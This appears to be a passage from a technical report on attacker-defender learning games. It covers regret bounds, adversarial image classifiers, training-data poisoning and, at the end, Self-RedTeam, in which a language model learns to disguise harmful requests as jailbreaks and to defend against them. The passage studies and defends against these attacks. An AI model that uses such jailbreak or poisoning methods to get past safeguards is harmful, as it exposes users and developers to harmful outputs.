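So far we have assumed that the defender knows the payoff table. A defender that has to learn the table while playing can benefit from seeing the attacker's moves, even if the attacker is impossible to predict.

Learning is usually measured by *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single action in every round, given the opponent's actual moves. Suppose the attacker in the small game plays A six times and B four times. Using defence 1 in all ten rounds would have let through 4.4 attacks on average, and using defence 2 would have let through 4.8. A defender that let through 5 attacks has a regret of 5 − 4.4 = 0.6.

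Against any mixture of attacks, the better of the two defences would have held the attacker's success rate to 46.7% or less. So over T rounds, the number of successful attacks is at most 0.467T plus the defender's regret. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the attacker's average success rate ends up no higher than the minimax value of 46.7%, and it approaches 20% if the attacker always plays A. Some algorithms achieve this using only the defender's own payoffs, so seeing the attacker's moves mainly affects how long the learning takes.

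Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs*, compare three kinds of feedback. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, K is the number of actions the learner has, and the last column leaves out constant factors:

| Algorithm | What the learner sees after each round | Regret grows like | T = 10,000 and K = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge | What every one of its actions would have earned | √(T log K) | 215 |
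| Exp3 | The payoff of the action it took | √(T K log K) | 2,146 |
| GP-MW | A noisy reading of that payoff, and the opponent's action | √(T log K) + γ_T √T | 215 + 100 γ_T |

*Hedge* uses *full-information feedback*. It keeps a weight for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it raises the relative weights of the actions that would have earned more.

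*Exp3* has only *bandit feedback*, so it has to estimate the payoffs of the actions it didn't take. It divides each payoff it sees by the probability of the action that produced it. An action with a probability of 1% therefore gets an estimate of 100 times its payoff when Exp3 takes it and zero otherwise. These estimates are right on average but very noisy, which is why K appears outside the logarithm in Exp3's bound. In the example, that bound is about 0.21 per round and Hedge's is about 0.02. Exp3 would need a million rounds to bring its bound down to Hedge's.

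### How GP-MW uses the opponent's moves

Full-information feedback is rarely available, since a defender doesn't normally find out what 99 other defences would have done. GP-MW tries to reconstruct it. It fits a Gaussian process to the payoffs the defender has measured so far, on the assumption that similar pairs of actions have similar payoffs. One round goes as follows:

1. The defender draws a defence from its current probabilities, which start out equal.
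2. It takes a noisy reading of its own payoff and sees which attack it faced.
3. For every defence, including those it didn't use, it asks the model for the payoff against that attack. It takes the best guess plus a multiple of the margin of error, and caps the result at 1.
4. It multiplies the probability of each defence by exp(−η(1 − r)), where r is the optimistic estimate from step 3 and η sets the speed of learning, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
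5. It adds the new reading to the model.

With T = 10,000 and K = 100, the recommended η is about 0.061. A defence with an estimate of 0.8 keeps 98.8% of its weight before the rescaling, and one with an estimate of 0.4 keeps 96.4%. The difference is small in a single round but adds up over hundreds of rounds.

The defender needs monitoring for step 3, because without seeing the attacker's action it couldn't work out how its other defences would have done in that round. Sometimes a summary of the action is enough. In one application that Sessa and colleagues consider, drivers choose routes through a road network, and a driver only has to see how full each road was, not who took which route.

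None of the five steps uses the attacker's payoffs. GP-MW needs perfect monitoring only in the standard sense, and it doesn't need constant-sum payoffs. Its regret bound holds whatever the opponents want and however they choose their moves. The attacker's payoffs are used only in the level-k reasoning that Dai and colleagues build on GP-MW.

### The price of learning the payoff function

γ_T in GP-MW's bound measures how hard the payoff function is to learn. It is the largest possible value of ½ log det(I + S/σ²), where σ² is the noise variance and S is the table of similarities between the T pairs of actions played. γ_T is small if each measurement also reveals a lot about other pairs.

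In the example with 10,000 rounds, GP-MW's figure is lower than Exp3's only if γ_T is less than about 19. If there are 100 attacks and 100 defences, the noise has a variance of 1, and the payoff of each attack-defence pair reveals nothing about any other pair, then γ_T is about 3,466. GP-MW's bound then exceeds the number of rounds many times over, so it is useless. For one common model of smooth functions, γ_T grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe both players' actions. Even with d = 2, this expression is about 780. The omitted constants could change these figures a great deal, but the formulas alone don't establish that GP-MW beats Exp3 in a game of this length.

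Sessa and colleagues got more encouraging results in their experiments. They generated ten random games with smooth payoffs and K = 30 actions per player, and ran each for T = 200 rounds, so the players could try fewer than a quarter of the 900 pairs of actions. Against an opponent that moved at random, GP-MW had much lower regret than a variant of Exp3. Hedge did best, but it received noise-free full information. GP-MW also had lower regret than the Exp3 variant when the two played each other.

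Both players in these games received the same payoff, so the Exp3 player, which Sessa and colleagues call an adversary, was trying to raise the same number as GP-MW. The games between the two algorithms are therefore weak evidence about real attackers. The results against a random opponent apply better to games with opposed payoffs, because a random opponent ignores its payoffs. GP-MW also knew the distribution that had generated the payoffs, which a real defender would have to guess.

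Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, treat GP-MW as one of a family of algorithms that make an optimistic estimate for every action and then update the probabilities. Their bound has √(γ_T T log(KT)) in place of the extra term γ_T√T, which raises the break-even value of γ_T in the example from about 19 to about 27. Their analysis is Bayesian and treats the payoff function as a random draw from a known distribution, while the original bound holds for any fixed function that is smooth enough.

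Li and colleagues show why the optimism matters with a two-by-two game in which one variant with too little of it can settle on the wrong action and never recover, so its regret grows in proportion to T. They fix this by drawing several plausible payoffs from the model and building an optimistic estimate from them. They report that their methods needed less than a tenth as many samples as conventional methods in tests that included random games with 50 actions per player.

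### Zero-sum games with unknown payoffs

GP-MW gets its advantage from smooth payoffs. In zero-sum games, seeing the opponent's moves can help even if the payoffs follow no pattern, at least when the learner is measured against the minimax value. *Nash regret* over T rounds is T times the minimax value minus the learner's total payoff. It never exceeds ordinary regret, because the best fixed action in hindsight averages at least the minimax value per round.

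Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves that a learner seeing its own noisy payoff and the opponent's action can keep Nash regret over T rounds to a constant times (log T)², in any finite zero-sum game and against any opponent. If the learner can't see the opponent's actions, Nash regret must grow at least as fast as √T in some games with two actions per player. Ignoring constants, (log T)² is 85 and √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds, they are 191 and 1,000.

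*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example behind the √T. In this report's terms, the defender has a safe defence, which earns 0 on average against both attacks, and a risky one, which earns 0 on average against a common attack and −1 against a rare one. The defender doesn't know which defence is safe. Each observed payoff is either +1 or −1, so payoffs that average 0 look like fair coin flips.

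If the attacker uses the rare attack in 1% of 10,000 rounds, the risky defence earns −0.01 on average. A defender that sees only its payoffs needs on the order of 10,000 of them to distinguish −0.01 from 0, so it will use the risky defence for much of the game. If it also sees the attacks, it can pick out the roughly 100 rounds with the rare attack. In those rounds the risky defence always gives −1 and the safe one gives +1 half the time, so a handful of payoffs is enough to tell them apart.

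An attacker can still slow the learning by holding back some of its attacks, since the defender measures only the attacks it faces. Zhang's algorithm starts by assigning the highest possible payoff to every pair of actions that has rarely occurred. It then estimates an equilibrium strategy and shifts the strategy's probabilities slightly after each observed move. If the attacker keeps favouring some attacks to exploit errors in the estimates, the defender can exploit that imbalance, and the extra payoff makes up for the loss from the errors.

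This guarantee is for very long games. In a two-by-two game of 65,536 rounds, the algorithm does not use its measurements of a pair of actions until it has nearly 5,000 of them. The constant in front of (log T)² also depends on the game.

A learner with more information can still do badly if its algorithm uses that information poorly. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) proves that Hedge, and simply playing the equilibrium of the estimated payoff table, can both have Nash regret of order √T even when the learner sees a noisy version of the whole table every round. An earlier algorithm by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, which observes the opponent's actions, has a guarantee of order √(nmT) for n and m actions. Ito and colleagues note that this is worse than what a standard bandit algorithm achieves without observing them. With 100 actions each and 10,000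 rounds, the guarantee comes to 10,000, compared with 2,146 for Exp3.

A defender with a more modest target may not need to see the attacks. Ito and colleagues compare the learner with the best guarantee that a single fixed action can give, which in the small game at the start limits the attacker to a 60% success rate. Their bound implies that against Tsallis-INF, an algorithm that uses only its own payoffs, the attacker's successes will on average exceed 60% of the rounds by at most 242, however long the game lasts. The excess stays bounded because the attacker's success rate approaches 46.7% or lower, and once the rate is below 60%, each further round reduces the excess on average.

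### When both players are learning

If both players learn, the zero-sum assumption can lower the regret bound even when neither sees the other's actions. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that if both players use Tsallis-INF in this setting, each player's regret is at most c₁ log T + √(c₂T). Both c₁ and c₂ depend on the game, and c₂ is zero if the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium.

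Low regret on both sides brings the players' average strategies close to equilibrium. The *duality gap* measures how close they are by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. For example, if the attacker always plays A and the defender always plays defence 1, the attacker could gain 0.6 by switching to B and the defender could gain nothing, so the gap is 0.6. When the two players' regrets are added, the payoffs they received cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss. The remainder, divided by T, equals the duality gap of the average strategies.

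The average strategy may be close to equilibrium while the current strategies keep swinging around it. The average then does little to protect a defender whose opponent can see the swings, so researchers also study whether the current strategies converge. *The Harder Path* (2026) recounts that, with exact full-information feedback, one standard algorithm's current strategies approach equilibrium faster than its averages do.

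Bandit feedback reverses this, so average strategies converge faster than current ones. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), the best possible gap after t rounds shrinks like t^(−1/2) for average strategies. For current strategies, it shrinks like t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for average strategies. For current strategies, it takes a million rounds in expectation and a hundred million with high probability.

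Seeing the opponent's moves removes most of this penalty. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives a method whose current strategies reach a gap of about √(d/t) after t rounds with high probability, where d is the number of actions per player. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better with this feedback. The method requires both players to see both actions and the same noisy payoff after every round, so each knows exactly what the other has measured.

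## An image classifier defended query by query

The photograph service in the earlier examples is a simplified version of a game that Dai and colleagues ran with real classifiers in 2020. They used two standard collections of small labelled pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes). The MNIST classifier labelled 99.25% of held-out pictures correctly, and the CIFAR-10 classifier 92.32%. Both classifiers are small by current standards, so the success rates below are mainly of historical interest. The game is still worth working through because Dai and colleagues explicitly state that a constant sum lets the defender know the attacker's payoff, and we can check where their players use that knowledge.

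### Moves and payoffs

Even a small picture consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which is too many for a method that has to learn from 150 rounds. Both players therefore use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and can expand those numbers back into a picture. Each game concerns a single test picture, and a round goes as follows:

1. The attacker compresses the test picture into two numbers for MNIST or eight for CIFAR-10. It shifts each number by at most 2 in either direction and expands the result into an altered picture.
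2. The defender compresses the altered picture, shifts the numbers by amounts of its own and expands them again.
3. The classifier assigns a probability to each of the ten labels for the defender's picture, and both players calculate their payoffs.

Each player acts by shifting the image's pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Neither player may change a pixel by more than 0.05 on CIFAR-10 or 0.2 on MNIST.

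The attacker's payoff, the *attack score*, is the highest probability of any wrong label, and the defender's payoff is 1 minus that. An attack succeeds if the score is higher than the probability of the right label, but a higher score doesn't always mean success. Suppose one attack on a picture of a cat gives probabilities of 0.52 for cat and 0.48 for dog, and another gives 0.30 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.35 for deer. The first attack fails with a score of 0.48 and the second succeeds with a score of 0.35, so a player that maximises the score would choose the attack that fails.

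Both payoffs come from the same ten probabilities, so subtraction is exact for a player that knows the right label.

### How a player chooses at levels 0, 1 and 2

As a formula, the optimistic estimate that a player's Gaussian process gives for a pair of actions is

α(a, d) = μ(a, d) + √β × σ(a, d),

where μ is the model's best guess, σ is its margin of error, and β sets how much the player values trying unfamiliar actions. The attacker's estimate is α_A and the defender's is α_D.

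The simplest level-0 strategy is *random search*, in which all actions are equally likely. Dai and colleagues also let level-0 players use learning algorithms such as Exp3 or GP-MW.

A level-1 attacker averages α_A(a, d) over the defences that a level-0 defender might draw, and picks the attack a¹ with the highest average. A level-2 defender works out a¹ and picks the defence with the highest α_D(a¹, d).

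In the photograph service, a level-0 defender might blur or crop with equal probability. Suppose the attacker's best guesses about the payoffs are correct, so that against this defender it expects an average of 0.45 from speckle and 0.35 from the patch. The attacker has used speckle often and the patch rarely, so it adds an uncertainty bonus of 0.05 to speckle and 0.20 to the patch. The optimistic estimates are then 0.50 and 0.55, so the level-1 attacker tries the patch. A level-2 defender that reproduces this calculation crops the picture, and the attacker earns only 0.1. A defender that knows the true payoffs but not the attacker's record would expect speckle and blur the picture, and the patch would earn 0.6.

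What the defender has to know depends on its level:

| The defender's level | What it has to know |
| --- | --- |
| 0, with random search | Nothing |
| 0, with GP-MW | Its own past payoffs and both players' past actions |
| 1 | The same, and the probabilities with which a level-0 attacker would choose its next attack |
| 2 | The same as GP-MW, and the attacker's past payoffs, the settings of the attacker's model, and the probabilities that the attacker expects of a level-0 defender |

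Dai and colleagues state that level 1 doesn't require the opponent's payoffs. This is true if the level-0 attacker searches at random, because the defender then knows the attacker's action probabilities without any data. But a level-0 attacker that uses GP-MW updates its probabilities after every payoff, so a level-1 defender must either know those payoffs or get the probabilities from another source. Inferring the attacker's payoffs by subtraction can therefore matter at level 1 too, whenever the attacker learns from its results.

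Level 2 has a modest theoretical advantage. Dai and colleagues bound the regret of a player at level 2 or higher by a constant times √(T β_T γ_T), where β_T is the value of β in the last round and γ_T measures how hard the payoff function is to learn. Their bound for GP-MW has the same term plus two others that are normally smaller. The better bound holds only if the opponent reasons exactly one level lower and the player predicts the opponent's actual choice.

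### Results on one picture and on several

The following table gives the average number of successful attacks in 150 rounds on one CIFAR-10 picture. Level-0 players searched at random.

| Attacker's level | Defender's level | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 70.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 113.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 70.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 54.0 |

When both players choose at random, 47% of attacks succeed. This rises to 75% if only the attacker moves up to level 1, and falls to 17% if only the defender does. Neither level-1 player uses its opponent's payoffs, so the largest changes from the 47% rate do not depend on calculating those payoffs by subtraction.

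The last two rows do depend on it. A level-1 defender prepares for a random attack, and an attacker that simulates those preparations gets 70.9 successes instead of 25.2. A level-2 defender cuts a level-1 attacker's successes from 113.1 to 54.0. Dai and colleagues did not match two level-1 players, so it is unclear how much of these gains a player could get without simulating its opponent. Their image experiments show that level 2 works when a player knows its opponent's payoffs, but they don't measure how much worse a level-2 player does when it has to guess them.

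Even with the right payoffs, the simulation is only approximate because there are too many possible shifts to average over exactly. A level-1 player instead samples 1,000 of them on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST, and a level-2 opponent has to approximate the same average. On an MNIST picture, a level-2 attacker facing a level-1 defender had 2.6 successes with 200 samples, 3.0 with 500 and 3.3 with 1,000.

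A level-2 player can also lose more if it misjudges its opponent. In games with randomly generated constant-sum payoffs, Dai and colleagues found that a level-3 player did much better against level 2 than a level-2 player did against level 1. They attribute this to the level-2 player's reliance on a single predicted action, which is probably wrong if the opponent isn't at level 1. A level-1 player spreads its preparations over everything the opponent might do.

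Dai and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 picture in the table, which was not typical, because it was about as hard to attack as to defend, so the effects of both would show clearly. They also report average counts over nine CIFAR-10 pictures, listed in the order of a chart's legend. If this is the same order as in their main results, there were 32.9 successes between level-0 players, 43.0 with a level-1 attacker and 12.2 with a level-1 defender. On that reading, the level-1 defender reduced successes by 63%, close to the 64% on the chosen picture, while the level-1 attacker increased them by 31%, about half the 61% on the chosen picture.

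On the same reading, the list has no level-2 counts for CIFAR-10, so the evidence for level 2 on several pictures comes from MNIST. Over 30 MNIST pictures, the attacker averaged 20.4 successes when both sides played at level 0, choosing at random. Against a level-1 defender, a level-2 attacker averaged 12.4 successes and a level-0 attacker 9.7. A level-1 attacker averaged 7.9 against a level-2 defender and 23.0 against a level-0 defender. Simulating the opponent thus helped the attacker only slightly, and it still had fewer successes than when both sides played at level 0. Dai and colleagues suggest that MNIST pictures are easier to defend than to attack and that sampling error contributed.

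### Attackers that ignore the defender

Dai and colleagues also tested the defender against *Parsimonious*, then one of the strongest attacks for attackers who can query a classifier but not look inside it. Parsimonious searches for the pixel changes that most increase the classifier's *loss*, which is large when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. It was designed for a classifier that always treats the same picture the same way.

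The test used 70 CIFAR-10 pictures that Parsimonious could attack successfully within 500 rounds when there was no defender. A level-1 defender gave these results:

- For 53 pictures, no attack succeeded.
- For 10 pictures, Parsimonious needed on average more than 3.5 times as many queries to succeed.
- For 7 pictures, Parsimonious succeeded while the defender was still trying out its first few transformations.

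This is a strong result against an attacker that doesn't account for an opponent. Parsimonious keeps changes that seemed to raise the loss but, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the defender may have caused the rise by changing the transformation. Against a defender that transformed pictures at random, Parsimonious had only 27.6 successes in 150 rounds, while their level-1 attacker had 113.1.

The effect was even larger against two attackers that use Gaussian processes but model the payoff as a function of the attack alone. Without a defender, these attackers succeeded in 70.1 and 67.0 of 150 rounds. A defender using a version of level 1 that needs less computation reduced both figures to less than one. In each round, it simulated the attacker's choice and prepared for it. This simulation requires the attacker's model, and therefore its payoffs, so this is the paper's clearest case of a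 level-1 defender for which the subtraction could be useful.

Many defences that transform the input have since looked strong against attacks designed for an undefended classifier, then lost much of their protection when attackers took the transformation into account. In a follow-up, *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning*, several of the same researchers (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2022) caution that even the most powerful image transformation may do poorly if the attacker can use the classifier's *gradients*, which give the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. The 53 protected pictures are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

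### Whether the setting has perfect monitoring

Dai and colleagues argue that the test against Parsimonious satisfies perfect monitoring in their strong sense. The defender receives every altered picture, so it knows the attacker's past actions. The game is constant-sum, so the defender can also work out the attacker's payoffs from its own.

The argument doesn't matter in this test because the defender doesn't use the attacker's payoffs. The defender waits for the altered picture, compresses it, and picks the transformation with the highest optimistic estimate for that picture. It needs only its own past payoffs and the pictures and transformations that produced them, so the defence would work just as well without knowing what Parsimonious had gained.

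The defender also sees the current attack before it replies, although the model assumes simultaneous moves. This order is natural for a real service, which can't transform a picture it hasn't received. But it removes most of the reason for reasoning at level 2, which is to predict the attack. Predicting the attack, and therefore knowing the attacker's payoff, is useful only to a defender that has to commit in advance, for example because it changes its settings once a day.

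The defender sees the altered picture but not the alteration, so Dai and colleagues treat the compressed picture itself as the attacker's action. This is enough for choosing a reply, but not for simulating an attacker whose own model is based on shifts, because the defender would need the original picture to work out the shift. A defender could perhaps guess the original from a long series of similar queries, but the paper doesn't test this.

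### The true-label problem

The most serious gap is that the defender needs the correct label to calculate its own payoff. In the experiments, the label comes with the test image. In a real service, a defender that knew the correct label could return it without running the classifier.

A real defender might instead have a person label one picture in a series of similar queries. The alterations are small, so that label would apply to the whole series. With less effort, the defender could trust the classifier's label for the first picture, hoping that the attacker began with an unaltered one.

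If the substitute label is wrong, the defender's subtraction gives the wrong payoff for the attacker. Suppose the picture shows a cat, but the attacker altered it before the first query and the classifier called it a dog. A later query leads to probabilities of 0.3 for cat and 0.6 for dog, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the other labels. The attacker's payoff is 0.6. The defender takes dog to be the right label, so it treats 0.3 as the highest probability of a wrong label, measures its own payoff as 0.7, and concludes that the attacker earned 0.3. It will also favour transformations that make the classifier more confident that the cat is a dog, which helps the attacker.

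The sum of the true payoffs is constant throughout this example. The inference fails because the defender measured the wrong quantity. From inside the service, the defender cannot tell a confident wrong label from a confident right one.

### What a remote attacker sees

Under perfect monitoring, the attacker would also see every transformation the defender has used, but someone who sends pictures to an online service would see none of them. This attacker receives at most the classifier's probabilities after the defender has applied a transformation.

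The attacker knows its own payoff because it has the original picture and knows what is in it. Since the payoffs sum to a constant, it could also work out the defender's payoff in every round by subtraction. But it can't see the defender's actions, so it wouldn't know which transformation produced that payoff. The defender can see the attacker's pictures but can't reliably measure a payoff.

This undermines the attacker's results more than the defender's. The level-1 attacker with 113.1 successes fits its model to pairs of attacks and transformations, which it could not form without the transformations. It could instead treat the defender as a source of noise and model the payoff as a function of its own action alone, as the two Gaussian-process attackers did with little success. It could also send the same picture several times and average the results, but this would use more queries. An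 attacker with its own copies of the classifier and the autoencoder could search for a transformation that would have produced the probabilities it received, though several might fit.

Many services return only a label, without a score, so the attacker learns whether an attack succeeded but not how close a failed attack came to succeeding.

### A game over training data

In Chen and colleagues' framework, *R2T2*, the attacker and defender compete over a classifier that is still learning rather than a finished one. The model trains on small batches of pictures that arrive from outside. The attacker intercepts each batch and slightly alters every picture, and the defender then applies a slight correction before the model learns from the result. The attacker wants the finished model to make mistakes on unaltered pictures.

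Neither player can observe the final result during training, so they measure payoffs on a *validation set* of clean, correctly labelled pictures that the model doesn't normally train on. The attacker's payoff in a round is the increase in the model's total loss on this set, and the defender's is minus that increase, which makes the game zero-sum. Both players can calculate the increase, so each knows the other's payoff.

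This defender uses a validation set to handle the true-label problem. It never sees a clean batch, so it needs clean pictures from somewhere else. In the experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10, it had 5,000 of them. The attacker doesn't need a validation set, because it sees every batch before altering it and can measure its progress on the clean version.

For a single training picture x, the mathematics of a level-1 player is short. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on that picture with respect to the model's internal settings, and let G be the sum of the same gradients over the validation set. Training changes the settings by −η g(x), where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on the validation set changes by

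−η G · g(x).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the picture also improves the model on the validation set. A level-1 attacker alters the picture in the direction that reduces this improvement fastest, possibly until learning from the picture makes the model worse. A level-1 defender alters it in the opposite direction. If both changes are small, the defender's change roughly cancels the attacker's, and Chen and colleagues saw this in some of their pictures.

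In this game, a player's level determines how much gradient information it can use, and players at higher levels take many small steps instead of a single step. The attacker moves first, so at level 2 and above it has to simulate the defender's correction. It can do this because the defender's payoff is the negative of its own. Here too, the player who moves second doesn't need the other's payoff. At every level, the defender starts from the altered batch and uses only its own payoff.

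Past rounds matter little to either player, because each round depends only on the model's current settings and the current batch. Chen and colleagues assume both players know those settings. An attacker who doesn't know them but has similar training data can instead train its own model and design its alterations for that model.

The table gives the model's accuracy on clean test images after training. The validation set was used for training only in the last row.

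| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack, no defence | 98.8% | 74.8% |
| Level-1 attack, no defence | 9.5% | 17.1% |
| Level-1 attack without access to the model, no defence | 11.7% | 15.8% |
| Level-1 attack, level-1 defence | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| No attack, level-1 defence | 97.2% | 71.4% |
| Training on the validation set alone | 91.2% | 51.8% |

Under attack, an undefended model's accuracy falls nearly to chance on MNIST and to not far above chance on CIFAR-10. The attack works as well, or nearly as well, when the attacker cannot see the model. The defence restores most of the lost accuracy on MNIST and about two thirds of it on CIFAR-10, but lowers accuracy by a few percentage points when nobody attacks.

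The last row shows what happens when a defender with 5,000 clean pictures discards everything the attacker has touched and trains on the clean pictures alone, with standard random editing to add variety. This gets within about four points of the level-1 defence on both datasets. When the defender trains on the clean pictures and also corrects the altered ones, accuracy reaches 95.3% and 56.7%, so the altered data are useful. But most of the protection seems to come from having clean data, which also lets the defender measure its payoff.

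Defences without that measurement did badly. With Crop Ensemble, which transforms images using random crops, the classifier's accuracy under the level-1 attack was 13.0% on MNIST and 22.1% on CIFAR-10.

Higher levels brought small gains. On CIFAR-10, a level-4 attacker reduced a level-1 defender's accuracy from 55.3% to 48.6%, and raising the defender to level 4 restored it to 55.3%.

Chen and colleagues then changed the attacker's payoff but not the defender's, so the two no longer summed to a constant. In one version, the attacker wanted the model to assign a particular label to as many pictures as possible. Without a defence, it succeeded with 78.1% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures that had other labels. Against a level-1 defender, it succeeded with 15.7%. In a second version, the attacker wanted the model to miss one particular class, and the defence cut its success rate from 98.1% to 20.4%.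 Estimating the attacker's payoff by subtraction would have given the wrong result in both cases, but this defender never used such an estimate.

### When the loss is not the error

So far, the players' payoffs have been scores and losses, used as proxies for whether the classifier gets the label right, which is what the players care about. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that using a proxy is harmless for the defender but not for the attacker.

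*Adversarial training* means training a classifier on pictures that an attack algorithm has altered to fool it. The developer runs both the attack and the classifier, so nothing about either side is hidden. Researchers usually describe it as a zero-sum game over the classification error, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still calls this formulation ubiquitous. But the error jumps from 0 to 1, so it gives no guidance to an algorithm that improves its answer in small steps. In practice both sides use a smooth loss, usually the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the right label.

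With suitable scaling, the loss is an upper bound on the error. A defender that lowers the loss therefore lowers the bound on its errors, but an attacker can raise the loss without causing any errors.

Robey and colleagues give an example that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose there are ten labels and an attacker can bring about one of two outcomes:

| | Right label | Most probable wrong label | Cross-entropy | Result |
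| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| Outcome B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Error |

In outcome A the classifier is unsure about every class but still gets the label right. An attacker that maximises the cross-entropy picks A and fails, although it could have picked B. The classifier then looks more robust than it is, and the defender trains on an image that did not fool the classifier.

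The attack score of Dai and colleagues would rank B higher here, since 0.51 is higher than 0.10. But the earlier cat example shows that the score can also rank a failure above a success. In the test against Parsimonious, Dai and colleagues replaced the score with the loss to match the attacker's goal, so the test has the problem Robey and colleagues describe.

Their solution is to give the players different objectives. The attacker maximises the *margin*, which is the classifier's raw score for a wrong label minus its raw score for the right one. The margin is positive exactly when the wrong label beats the right one, so an attacker that finds the highest possible margin also finds an error if there is one. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy on the pictures the attacker has found.

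With these objectives the game isn't zero-sum, or even strictly competitive. In the example, the attacker prefers B because its margin is positive there, and the defender also prefers B because its loss is lower. A defender that treated its own loss as the attacker's gain would wrongly conclude that the attacker did better in A. Rescaling can't correct this, because both players rank B above A, and in a strictly competitive game their rankings would be opposite.

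The attacker and defender are still in conflict over errors. Robey and colleagues point out that the game is still zero-sum if both players use the true classification error, and that their attacker's problem is equivalent to the original one. So their argument concerns the numbers that the two algorithms optimise more than the interests of the two sides. The subtraction depends on those numbers, however, because a defender that wants to predict an attack algorithm has to know what the algorithm is maximising.

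In experiments on CIFAR-10, the main benefit of the new method was stability. Classifiers trained in the usual way often lose robustness late in training. One such classifier labelled 46.7% of attacked pictures correctly at its best and 39.9% at the end, while a classifier trained with the new method went from 45.7% to 45.4%. Against a different attack, the gap at the end was smaller, 42.6% versus 44.1%. The two classifiers were about equally robust at their best, so a developer who stops training at the right moment gains little from the new method.

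The new attack also matched AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, to within 0.17 percentage points on nine of the most robust classifiers then available. It needed fewer steps and no restarts, but had to search separately for each of the nine wrong labels. An existing attack that also targets specific wrong labels did at least as well with the same number of steps.

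## Language models trained against an automated attacker

Developers can train a language model to answer safely by having a second model attack it. The attacker writes requests meant to draw out a harmful reply, the defender answers, and a *judge*, usually another language model, scores the outcome. A learning algorithm then adjusts each player's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make text with a good score more likely.

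The developer runs all three models and can store every request, reply and score. The developer therefore has perfect monitoring, even in the strong sense that includes payoffs, and doesn't need to calculate the attacker's payoff by subtracting the defender's from the constant sum. The players, however, usually get no transcript of earlier rounds, so those rounds affect them only through changes to their weights. Within a round, the defender reads the request before replying, so it never has to predict one.

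### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both sides. Their method, Self-RedTeam, repeats the following round:

1. The program picks a *seed*, a plain request from a dataset called WildJailbreak. Half of the seeds are harmful, and half are harmless requests that look similar.
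2. In the attacker's role, the model rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious.
3. In the defender's role, the same model sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
4. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, labels the request as harmful or harmless, the reply as harmful or harmless, and the reply as a refusal or not.
5. The program calculates both payoffs from these labels and updates the weights.

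Half of the seeds skip step 2, so the defender also trains on plain requests. In both roles, the model reasons before it writes, and neither the other role nor the judge sees this reasoning.

The defender gains an amount r_h if its reply is harmless and loses r_h if it is harmful. It also gains r_r for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r_r for doing the opposite. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the total. If both amounts are 1, the payoffs are:

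| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

This part of the game is exactly zero-sum, and refusing harmless requests lowers the defender's payoff. The full payoffs aren't zero-sum, because each role also gains a fixed amount for keeping to the required format and loses the same amount for breaking it. The attacker likewise gains or loses a fixed amount depending on whether it keeps harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. If these amounts are also 1, the payoffs add up to 3 when both roles follow the rules, and each breach lowers the sum by 2.

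A model that plays both sides can't simply maximise the sum of its payoffs, because the zero-sum parts would cancel. In Self-RedTeam, each role's payoff changes the probability only of the text written in that role. The program also standardises payoffs separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found particularly important.

They chose shared weights partly to save memory and partly so that the model would find its own blind spots. One side effect was that Llama models learned to refuse in the attacker's role too, in fewer than 10% of the saved versions.

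Liu and colleagues tested the method on five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded 74.2% of the time before training and 37.2% after. When the defender trained on a fixed set of requests instead, the rate was 50.5%, so training against an attacker that also learns seems to have helped. The model also answered slightly fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, 96.9% compared with 99.2% before training. After training on fixed requests, it answered 98.8% of them.

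Training for both versions also included ordinary questions. Without these questions, self-play cut the attack success rate further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o in a test of ordinary instructions fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Neither player's payoff depended on the quality of ordinary answers, so the game did not train the model to preserve it.

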